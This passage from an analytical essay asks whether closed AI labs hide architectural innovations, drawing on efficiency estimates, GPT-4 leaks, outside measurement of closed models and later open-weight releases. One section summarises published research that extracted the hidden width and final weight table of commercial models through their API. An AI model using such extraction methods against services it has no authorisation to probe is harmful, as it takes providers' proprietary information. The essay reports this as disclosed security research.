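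Whitfill presents evidence suggesting that end-to-end estimates of this kind are too high, although we should expect them to be too low if the largest labs are hiding the best ideas. The exponent for training text, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the training method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Ho and colleagues calculate the rate of progress by dividing by β, so they may have overstated the rate by a factor of about nine.

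With this correction, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and efficiency would improve by 1.12× a year instead of 2.8×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Still, the objection means we can't treat end-to-end estimates as a neutral measure of what closed labs have achieved. Estimating each developer's software quality separately would be one way to address this problem.

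### Public speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible, using the same text and the same eight chips. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with a description of the architecture, a training curve and a time, so readers don't have to guess what the contestants did.

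Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record-setting run needed. That number fell about 30-fold from a GPT-2-style starting recipe, with the training text held constant. This averages to a gain of about 1.6× a year over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. Better hardware use and other savings that don't reduce the number of operations contributed only about 1.1× over the whole competition.

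For models of this scale, the component study implies a gain of 1.58× a year between 2012 and 2023. This is close to the speedrun's rate, but the component study's period includes the switch to transformers and the speedrun's doesn't. For 2019 to 2023, where both sources apply, the speedrun implies a total gain of 6.77×, 2.4 times the component study's 2.85×.

Gundlach thinks the component study probably missed some innovations from those years. But the difference could also arise because contestants tailored their methods to this one test, or because some tricks don't work in larger models. Keller Jordan, the speedrun's founder, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Models with 1.5 billion parameters showed only slightly smaller gains, but they are still tiny compared with frontier models.

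The 6.77× gain for 2019 to 2023 is also an estimate. The competition only began in 2024, so the figure assumes that the average rate for 2019 to 2026 applied in those four years. Some of the improvement through 2026 came from later ideas such as Muon, which the component study rightly left out. If progress was faster after 2023, the comparison exaggerates how much the study missed.

The speedrun is an open competition, so any innovations it reveals are public, and a lab that wants to protect an idea won't submit it. The 2.4× difference may show that the component study missed some known techniques, but it can't show that frontier labs have secret ones.

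The speedrun is still useful evidence about architectural stagnation. When Gundlach had Claude sort the records by main innovation, architecture accounted for the largest share of the improvement. The architecture category was broad and each record got only one label, so the exact share means little. But people with modest resources have evidently kept finding useful changes to a well-studied design, at least at small scale.

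### What else can fill the gap

End-to-end estimates tend to be higher than component estimates. A similar gap appears between models whose architecture is public, so hidden architecture, though it could explain the difference, is not the only possible explanation. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two architectures seem far too similar to account for that. Either the 10× estimate is too high or most of the gain came from something other than architecture.

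Better data is one possible explanation, and Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for it. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages, but now they filter their text heavily and add synthetic material aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. They also spend a lot on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion by 2025. Patel and Han's experiment, in which data contributed more than recipes, supports Millidge's view.

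Gundlach is more sceptical and suspects that higher-quality text improved efficiency by only 2× to 4× between GPT-2 and recent replications, if the amount of text is held fixed. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, which was wasteful, so part of the apparent gain from newer datasets comes from repeating text less. Data also probably matters more for benchmark scores than for the measure used in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which was how well models predict a fixed collection of text. Closed labs can keep their data secret too, so a gap might be evidence of hidden progress without being evidence of hidden architecture.

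Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, can raise benchmark scores without changing the network's architecture. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly 10× more compute. Labs publish so little about the compute they use for post-training that outsiders can't reliably tell whether gains come from better methods or more compute.

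Greater scale can produce apparent progress even when nobody has a new idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually treat algorithmic progress as whatever growth in capability they can't attribute to compute. In the simplest version, capability C equals software quality A times training compute T, so they calculate A as C/T. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which better software helps only if there is enough compute to exploit it:

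C = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose software quality, A, stays at 100 while T rises from 10 to 20. Capability, C, rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 20 × 20 = 400, so C/T rises from 10 to 20. A researcher who used C/T to measure software quality would conclude that it had doubled, although it hadn't changed.

Byrnes makes the same criticism of the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models became larger, their method might count this as seven years of algorithmic progress. One commenter doubted this, because the data contain many models from different years and of different scales, so the analysis should in principle show that newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute. That requires enough comparable models, but labs tended to adopt new methods and increase compute at the same time.

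Whether a measurement shows progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over transformers without a mixture of experts stays at 2×. A recent baseline is better for judging whether architecture has stagnated, because the gain over an old one keeps growing from a single invention, the 2017 transformer.

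Finding no gap wouldn't rule out hidden architecture either. The ablations showed that a component estimate is likely to be too high if it multiplies separate gains, and this error could offset the omission of secret innovations. The table shows how secrecy affects each estimate and whether the estimate is likely to overstate or understate software progress at frontier labs.

| Method | Source | Exposure to secrecy | Likely direction of error |
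|---|---|---|---|
| Test known innovations | Gundlach and colleagues | High: omits undisclosed methods, and ends in 2023 | Too low from omissions, but extrapolation could push it either way |
| Rebuild public recipes | Patel and Han | High: includes only open models | Too low |
| Add up rough gains | Byrnes | High: includes only innovations the author has heard of | Too low |
| Fit a trend to models' prediction error | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Medium: needs each model's size and amount of training text | Either way, with the rate possibly ninefold too high |
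| Compare benchmark scores with compute | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Medium: needs compute estimates and knowledge of distillation | Either way, but too high if read as architectural progress alone |
| Track public speedrun records | Gundlach | High: contestants share only public methods | Too low from omissions, too high where tricks don't scale |

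## What did leaks and outside measurements reveal about closed models?

Outsiders can learn about a closed model from leaks or by using the service and measuring how the model behaves. The best-known leak, about GPT-4, suggested that OpenAI had probably made a large architectural change, but Google researchers had published the idea behind it well before OpenAI trained the model.

### The GPT-4 leak

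In January 2023, before GPT-4 was released, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *The AI Brick Wall* that dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, were nearing the limit of what anyone could afford to train. It estimated that training a dense model would cost about $300 million at 1 trillion parameters and $30 billion at 10 trillion. The firm offered its subscribers an account of the techniques OpenAI would use in GPT-4 to get past this limit, and said companies had presented all of them at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

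In March 2023, OpenAI confirmed only that GPT-4 was a transformer-style model. The same month, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The article, quoted in Thompson's *GPT-4* (2023), drew on eight people familiar with the company's inside story. It is unclear how many of them vouched for the figure, or whether any had worked on the model.

George Hotz, a hacker who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, gave a different account in June on *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space. He said that GPT-4 was an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part, and that it ran 16 inferences. He claimed to know only "some rough numbers", and the show notes call the discussion "mostly rumor". Hotz also said that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times. In a normal mixture of experts, the experts sit inside the layers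 of a single network and are trained together, so Hotz may have heard the numbers without knowing the design.

Soumith Chintala of Meta, who co-founded the PyTorch software library, replied on Twitter that he might have heard the same. His reply shows the rumour was circulating among AI researchers, but he could have got it from the same source as Hotz. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's secret has been revealed* points out that neither of them worked at OpenAI. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing AI, was probably in a better position to know, but only hinted at it.

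The most detailed account came in July, when SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). Its figures came from "many sources", none of them named, and soon leaked from behind the paywall. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), they described a network of 120 layers and about 1.8 trillion parameters, in which each token passed through two of 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each.

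Hotz's numbers multiply to 1.76 trillion parameters and SemiAnalysis's to 1.78 trillion, so the two accounts nearly agree on the total but differ on the number of experts. The number 16 appears in both with different meanings, which suggests that someone garbled it.

SemiAnalysis's figures are consistent with each other. Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Two experts have 222 billion parameters, and the leak gives 13 trillion training tokens, so the run would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If OpenAI's A100 chips (Nvidia's main AI chip at the time) ran at 40% of their peak speed and cost $1.50 an hour each, the run would have cost $58 million, close to the leaked $63 million. However, the figures would also agree if analysts had calculated the cost from the others, so the agreement doesn't show that the underlying figures are right.

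In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that OpenAI's state-of-the-art model has approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. This was the first public statement about the model's size by a named person with close business ties to OpenAI. At the same event Nvidia referred to a 1.8-trillion-parameter model as "GPT-MoE", and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) treated this as a possible accidental confirmation.

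Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so Huang may have known the true figure. But the number had been public for eight months, and he may have been repeating it. The keynote doesn't support the leak's finer details either. Huang multiplied the full 1.8 trillion parameters by "several trillion" training tokens, as one would for a dense model, and arrived at 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The leak implies a similar total, but from far more tokens and far fewer active parameters.

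OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed any of this. In August 2026 a Chinese-language article on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) still described the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters as an estimate. On this evidence, GPT-4 was very likely a mixture of experts and probably had close to that many parameters. The claim that it had 16 experts is plausible but comes from anonymous sources, and the claim about 16 inferences is based on little more than a rumour.

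### Which kind of secret it was

Mixtures of experts are about 30 years old. In June 2020, Google researchers built GShard, a translation model of this kind with 600 billion parameters. In January 2021 they published the Switch Transformer, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters and sent each token to one expert. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters and sent each token to two experts, the same routing that SemiAnalysis later attributed to GPT-4. Google had therefore published models of a similar size and type before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

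OpenAI was therefore concealing its use of a published idea, probably along with the tuning that made the idea work in a model of that size. The secrecy wouldn't distort a count of inventions, but it would badly distort a history of what frontier labs were building. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM, whose designs were public, were all dense. Even in July 2023, Patel and Wong said they could easily name 50 companies training dense transformers. Someone who relied on official descriptions could have concluded that the frontier had kept the same basic design since GPT-3, even though OpenAI had probably abandoned it at least a year earlier.

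Hotz generalized from the case that a company is secretive when it is "hiding something that's not that cool". Patel and Wong similarly argued that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because competitors could replicate it. Both explanations may be right about GPT-4, but one case can't show that labs never hide real inventions.

Leaks also tend to contain facts that are easy to remember and repeat, such as the number of parameters or experts. A new way of stabilising training might take pages of equations to explain, and few people outside the lab would see why it mattered. The leaked list that The Decoder summarised doesn't explain how OpenAI made GPT-4's performance so predictable from much smaller models. Later rumours have been similar. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Phoenix reported claims that it had 10 trillion parameters and could take in 1.5 million tokens at once, but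 nothing about how the network worked.

### What output scores give away

Measurements don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. The most exact of them uses a basic fact of linear algebra. Just before a language model chooses a token, it holds a list of d numbers, where d is the width of its last hidden layer. It multiplies this list, h, by a fixed table of numbers, W, to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

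z = Wh.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand. The list z is therefore very long, but the model can vary it in only d independent ways.

Suppose a tiny model has three tokens in its vocabulary and a width of 1, meaning its hidden layer holds one number. Its scores for the three tokens might always be multiples of (1, 2, −1), such as (3, 6, −3) or (−2, −4, 2). These all lie on one line in three-dimensional space, so an outsider who saw enough of them could tell that the width was 1. In a real model, the scores fill a space with as many dimensions as the model's width.

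Two teams applied this principle to commercial models in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, found that two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The team also recovered the final table W for both, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. They determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld the number. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, independently estimated it at about 4,096. After Carlini's team warned them, OpenAI and Google restricted the features that had exposed the scores.

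The width is a hard fact about the architecture, but it reveals little else about the network. A standard dense transformer with L layers and width d has roughly 12Ld² parameters. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, this gives 174 billion, close to the actual 175 billion. A model with a width of 4,096 and a typical 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion parameters, unless it was a mixture of experts, which could have many times more at the same width.

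### Speed and price

A model's speed and price suggest how many parameters it uses for each token. To produce a token, the chips must read all of those parameters from memory, and when they serve only a few users at once, reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

Patel and Wong argued that GPT-4 had to be sparse, meaning that each token used only some of its parameters. People read between 250 and 1,000 words a minute, so they estimated that a chatbot must produce about 8 to 33 tokens a second. They calculated that a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time, couldn't run a dense model with 1 trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, and that the practical limit was about 300 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100s, for only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

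This argument depends on a separate source for the model's total size. A dense model with 200 billion parameters could also have run at reading speed. Patel and Wong could infer a sparse model from speed and price only because they already believed, from their sources, that GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters.

The estimates also depend heavily on things outsiders don't know, as a simplified calculation shows. GPT-4 cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, and SemiAnalysis estimated that an A100 costs $1.50 an hour in a large cluster. At that rate, a dollar pays for 2,400 seconds on the chip. If each parameter takes up 2 bytes and the chip reads 1 trillion bytes a second, half its rated maximum, it can read 1.2 × 10¹⁵ parameters in that time.

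If half of the price is profit, a dollar of chip time has to produce about 33,000 tokens. A chip that serves one user at a time can therefore read 36 billion parameters per token. But providers usually process a batch of tokens for several users together, so each reading of the parameters serves all of them. In general,

N = B × R × (1 − m) × p,

where N is the number of parameters the chips read at each step, B is the number of tokens in the batch, R is the number of parameters they can read per dollar, m is the profit margin and p is the price per token. The table shows N for several combinations of batch size and margin.

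| Batch size | No profit | 50% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 billion | 36 billion | 14 billion |
| 8 | 576 billion | 288 billion | 115 billion |
| 32 | 2.3 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 461 billion |

The largest answer is 160 times the smallest. If OpenAI stored each parameter in 1 byte instead of 2, every figure would double.

Speed helps narrow the range. Eight of these chips could run a model with 288 billion parameters at about 14 tokens a second, but one with 1.2 trillion at only 3.5. A user who measured 14 tokens a second could rule out the larger model if the company used eight chips. With 32 chips working together perfectly, the larger model would run just as fast, and each reading of its parameters would cost the same as on eight.

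A mixture of experts complicates this further, because tokens in the same batch go to different experts. Suppose that a layer has 16 experts, as in SemiAnalysis's account, and sends each token to two of them at random. A batch of eight tokens will need between ten and eleven experts on average, and a batch of 32 will need nearly all 16. In a busy service the chips may therefore read most of the network at every step, and an analyst who takes N for the number of active parameters will overestimate that number. In very large batches the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and cost again depends on the number of active parameters. Outsiders rarely know which situation applies.

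### Counting obscure facts

A third approach estimates the total number of parameters from how much a model knows. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it can answer reliably only if it has stored the year in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found in controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that can recall more facts must therefore have more parameters.

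Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask when an institution was founded. Others name a little-known computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper. Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted the line

A = α log₁₀(N) + β,

where A is the share of questions answered correctly and N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li read the line in reverse.

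Li checked the method by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. For mixtures of experts, the score followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number of active ones. This makes sense, because a fact can be stored in any expert, including those that most tokens don't use.

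Because the line is logarithmic, five extra percentage points in score double the size estimate. Li put GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Claude Opus 4.8 came out at 236 billion, far below the 1.3 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6, but Li attributes this to the newer model's tendency to decline to answer. Estimates above 1 trillion are especially uncertain because only two of the open models used to fit the line were that large.

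The first version of the paper gave much larger estimates, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. For *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The code replaced negative scores in a tier with zero, although Li's paper said it didn't, and this inflated the scores of small models that guessed wrongly. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimates for the largest models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The researchers stressed that they had no confidence in the new figure either.

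Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days, and listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different scoring choices. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions, but the choice of scoring rule still changes individual estimates by a factor of 2 or 3.

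The revised test offers a rough check on the GPT-4 leak. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to about 625 billion parameters on Li's line, with a range from about 200 billion to 2 trillion that just includes the leaked 1.8 trillion. This range is too wide for a useful estimate of the model's sparsity, which is calculated by dividing total parameters by active ones. If GPT-4 used about 222 billion parameters per token, as the leak implies, it could be anything from a dense model to one that uses a ninth of its parameters at a time.

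*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) more cautiously estimates only a lower bound on a model's size. It uses famous texts, such as religious scriptures and classic novels, that nearly every developer includes in its training data, and measures how well a model predicts the next word from fragments of different lengths. The more of the text a model has memorised, the more parameters it must have at minimum. The bounds held for a broad set of open-weight models. For closed models, they matched the order of companies' product ranges and suggested that some developers had greatly enlarged their models between generations while others had kept theirs within a strict size limit.

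### Why new mechanisms stay hidden

Phoenix reported that every OpenAI model from o1 to GPT-5.5 was essentially made by further training a base from the time of GPT-4o. Li's comparison of models' wrong answers to questions about obscure facts casts doubt on this. Two models that share a base should often make up the same falsehoods, but successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 rarely did, which suggests that OpenAI had trained new bases. Neither source is conclusive, and a new base could still have the old architecture.

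Outside measurements reveal far more about a network's size, and sometimes its sparsity, than about how its parts work. Many designs can share the same width, and a low price could come from more efficient attention, smaller experts, better chips or a company's willingness to lose money.

The test of obscure facts is particularly unsuited to finding new mechanisms, because it works only if architecture has little effect on how many facts a model of a given size can recall. Li found that among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size. The two researchers who criticised Li's first version found the same when they analysed the data in several other ways. This stability lets Li compare old and new models on a single line. But if a closed lab invented a design that stored twice as many facts per parameter,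 the test would make its model appear twice as large as it was.

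## What did released weights and technical reports show later?

Released weights and technical reports can reveal how a network's parts work, which outside measurements can't. Since early 2024, several companies that run closed models have each published the design of at least one model. Almost every architectural feature they revealed had already been public, often for years. But these companies chose what to publish, and Google's open models lacked a major feature of its closed ones.

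### gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of which are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and a router sends each token to four of them. The smaller model has 24 layers with 32 experts each and also uses four per token.

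In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka found nothing in gpt-oss that looked novel at first glance. The most surprising choice was to use fewer, larger experts when developers had been moving towards many small ones. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, while a Qwen3 model of similar size has 128.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, half of the attention layers let each token draw on the whole text, and the other half limit it to a window of 128 tokens. OpenAI describes this alternation as "following GPT-3". Sebastian Raschka, a specialist in these architectures, hadn't known that GPT-3 worked this way until he went back to its paper, where the design had been public since 2020.

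OpenAI also changed how attention weights add up. Normally, each token gives scores to the tokens it can draw on, and the model converts these scores into weights that sum to 1. A token therefore has to draw on something even when nothing is relevant. In gpt-oss, each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) learns an extra number b:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)),

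where sᵢ is the score of token i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score of 0. Without the extra term, each would get a weight of 1/2. With b = 0, each gets 1/3, and with b = 3, each gets about 1/22, so the head draws on almost nothing. OpenAI compares this to "off-by-one attention" and "attention sinks", both of which other researchers had described in 2023. Off-by-one attention is the special case in which b is always 0.

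OpenAI stored the expert weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which each block of 32 four-bit numbers shares an eight-bit scale. This averages 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per parameter, compared with the common 16. The larger model therefore takes up about 65 GB, so it fits on a single 80 GB chip. A group of technology companies had published the format as an open standard in 2023. The format is more a way of storing the network's numbers than a part of its design, but it affects which designs are affordable to run.

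The remaining parts of gpt-oss, such as the way it encodes each token's position, came from papers published between 2019 and 2023. One small change in the released code has no well-known precedent. OpenAI clips extreme values inside the feedforward network and adds a constant to one of the network's signals.

Outsiders don't know when OpenAI first used most of these features. It might have added the learned number b to a closed model years earlier, or tried it first in gpt-oss. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions techniques "informed by" OpenAI's most advanced internal models, including o3, but this doesn't necessarily mean those models used the same architecture.

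gpt-oss-120b was also a small training run by frontier standards. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train it. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of what the leaked figures imply for GPT-4 three years earlier. OpenAI would have had little reason to include a design that helps only in much larger runs.

### Gemma and Gemini

Google publishes far more about Gemma, its open-weight family, than about Gemini. Gemma 2 (June 2024) alternated full-attention layers with local layers, which attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 (March 2025) used five local layers for every full one and shortened the window to 1,024 tokens. Raschka notes that the windows hardly affected model quality in Google's own tests.

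Gemma 2 also capped its attention scores, replacing each score s with 50 × tanh(s/50). This leaves small scores almost unchanged but stops any score from exceeding 50, which helps keep training stable. Google credited the idea to a 2016 paper and replaced it in Gemma 3 with another published method.

The Gemini reports contain little detail about architecture. In December 2023 Google described Gemini 1.0 as a transformer with efficient forms of attention, and cited one published example of these. In February 2024 it announced that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts and could find facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens. Google attributed this to improvements in nearly every part of the system, including the architecture, but didn't explain them. The result is the strongest hint of undisclosed architecture in any of these reports, because no open model of the time could do anything similar.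 It doesn't prove that Google had invented a new form of attention, since public methods for spreading a long text over many chips already existed.

Gemma is a poor guide to Gemini's architecture. Google says it builds Gemma from the same research and technology as Gemini, but Gemma 1, 2 and 3 were all dense, whereas the most important architectural choice in Gemini 1.5 Pro was to use a mixture of experts. We know about this difference only because Google disclosed it.

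Google did reveal one feature that it presented as its own invention. Gemma 3n, a model for phones previewed in May 2025, uses "per-layer embeddings", which give each layer its own table of information about every token in the vocabulary. A phone can keep these tables outside its fastest memory. Google said that the next version of Gemini Nano, its closed model for phones, would share the architecture. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had adopted a related technique in December 2024, but Google may have started work on its version earlier.

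### Models that companies used in their own products

OpenAI and Google built gpt-oss and Gemma for release, so they could leave out anything they wanted to protect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead released models it had used in its own products. In March 2024 it published the weights of Grok-1, which it had finished pretraining in October 2023. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters and sends each token to two of eight experts, as does Mixtral, the open-weight model Mistral released in December 2023. Grok-1's code also caps attention scores (at 30), a technique Google described for Gemma 2 in June 2024.

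In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2, which it had used in 2024. It again has eight large experts, plus a feedforward network that is always active and works much like the shared expert from a 2022 paper. Neither release contained a major new mechanism, and xAI couldn't have removed one from either without changing the model. But xAI chose when to release them, and by August 2025 it was already selling Grok 4, whose design it had not published.

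Character.AI, a chatbot company, described its system in June 2024, when it was handling more than 20,000 queries a second. To save memory, it gave full attention to only one layer in six and limited the rest to a window of 1,024 tokens. All the heads in a layer shared one set of stored information, an idea the company's chief executive, Noam Shazeer, had published in 2019. Neighbouring layers shared stored information too. Together these measures cut the memory needed for attention by a factor of more than 20, and Character.AI said its serving costs had fallen 33-fold since late 2022.

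Researchers at MIT had published the idea of sharing memory between layers only a month before Character.AI's disclosure. Character.AI was already using the idea at full scale, so it had probably started before the researchers published. Of these disclosures, this is the best candidate for an architectural idea that a company found early and kept secret for a while.

Nine months later, Gemma 3 had the same one-in-six ratio and 1,024-token window. Shazeer had returned to Google in August 2024. There is no evidence that Shazeer brought the ratio along, and Google could easily have found it by testing. But Raschka suspects that staff moving between labs helps explain why their architectures are so alike. If so, an innovation can be common knowledge among the labs without being public.

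Microsoft AI's 109-page report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a closed reasoning model in unusual detail. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. LLM Reference's *MAI-Thinking-1* lists the weights as unreleased, so outsiders can't check the report's description against the model.

Microsoft's researchers say they took the five-to-one attention pattern from Gemma 3 but shortened the window to 512 tokens. They also credit Nvidia for a method that compresses each token's numbers before sending them to the experts, which reduces traffic between chips. Each routed layer has 512 experts and uses eight of them per token.

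Much of what Microsoft added was measurement. For each proposed change, the researchers trained models of several sizes. They fitted a curve f to the error that the existing design reached at each cost, then calculated the efficiency gain

EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′,

where C′ is the cost of the new version and L′ is its error. The numerator is what the existing design would have cost at the same error. The researchers ran these tests at several scales because, in their experience, the apparent benefit of an innovation often shrinks as compute grows.

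One test compared two ways of arranging the experts. Microsoft alternates expert layers with ordinary dense ones, but developers more commonly put experts in every layer. With a shared expert added, the common arrangement had an EG of 1.03 over Microsoft's when measured by arithmetic operations, but only 0.82 when measured by training time. Microsoft kept its own arrangement, although it is slightly worse by operation count, the measure that studies of algorithmic progress generally use. Google's GShard had already alternated the two kinds of layer in 2020, but outsiders did not know that this arrangement was still worth using on Microsoft's hardware.

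Microsoft also found that using more experts made training more efficient, by about 1.19× for 512 experts and 1.35× for 1,024, compared with 256. It chose 512 to balance the model's quality against the speed of training and running it. So even a complete description of a finished model may leave out a more compute-efficient design that its developer has already tested.

In late 2026 two more companies released large models with familiar parts. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) describes Mistral Large 4, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters and sends each token to four of 128 experts plus a shared one. Mistral offered a preview on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company planned the gap so that developers, security specialists and governments could test the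 model. Mistral also used those three weeks for more reinforcement learning, which improved the model's coding.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 55 billion. Amazon labels it a mixture of experts with MXFP4 weights, the format OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. (The download page lists only 598 billion parameters, probably because it counts each packed pair of 4-bit numbers as one.) We can infer little from Ergo about Nova, Amazon's closed family. As of March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, Amazon had not disclosed how many layers, attention heads or parameters the Nova models have.

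### What open developers introduced

Companies that routinely release their weights are a useful comparison group. If closed labs had been hiding many architectural inventions, we might expect to find that those labs already knew some of the open developers' best ideas. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the two most influential examples, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, to May and December 2024.

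DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention. When a transformer writes text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer. With 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each, as in DeepSeek-V2, standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer. DeepSeek's researchers trained the model to compress the keys and values into 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode position, and to reconstruct what each head needs. This reduces the memory from about 503 GB to 9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens and a network of 60 layers, at two bytes per number.

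The designs that closed labs have disclosed use older methods and save about as much memory. The table's last column is an average over all layers for a very long text, and it leaves out the short local windows because they use little memory.

| Design | Numbers stored per token in a full-attention layer | Layers with full attention | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, 128 heads | 32,768 | All | 32,768 |
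| DeepSeek-V2 | 576 | All | 576 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 1 in 2 | 512 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2,048 | 1 in 6 | 341 |

The table shows that OpenAI and Microsoft had a workable alternative to DeepSeek's compression. Neither used the compression in these models, although it had been public for 15 months when OpenAI released gpt-oss and for two years when Microsoft published its report. The models differ in size and quality, so the table doesn't show which method is best.

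DeepSeek's second idea, published in January 2024, was to split each expert into several smaller ones. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is cut into four and each token uses eight of the resulting 64, the amount of arithmetic stays the same, but there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations. This lets the model divide knowledge between experts much more finely. DeepSeek also kept one or more shared experts active for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small experts in each routed layer and uses eight of them per token, plus a shared one.

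Routers tend to overuse a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. The penalty can interfere with learning to predict text. DeepSeek-V3's developers instead added a bias to each expert's score, lowering it slightly when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. Suppose expert A scores 0.50 for a token, expert B scores 0.45, and the biases move by 0.001 per training step. If A is overloaded and B underused for 30 steps, their adjusted scores become 0.47 and 0.48, and the token goes to B. The bias affects only which expert the router chooses, not how much weight that expert's output gets.

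This last idea may be overrated. Microsoft researchers found that a penalty like the one Google used in 2020 worked about as well, as long as they measured each expert's use across the whole batch of training text instead of within small parts of it.

No closed lab is known to have had any of these three mechanisms first. OpenAI said it had already found some of the ideas behind DeepSeek's reasoning model, but that claim concerned training, not architecture. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek had innovated in handling attention memory and in pushing mixtures of experts further. This suggests that Anthropic had not been using the same methods for years, but doesn't prove it, because Amodei had no obligation to reveal Anthropic's methods. Other labs might already have been using these methods.

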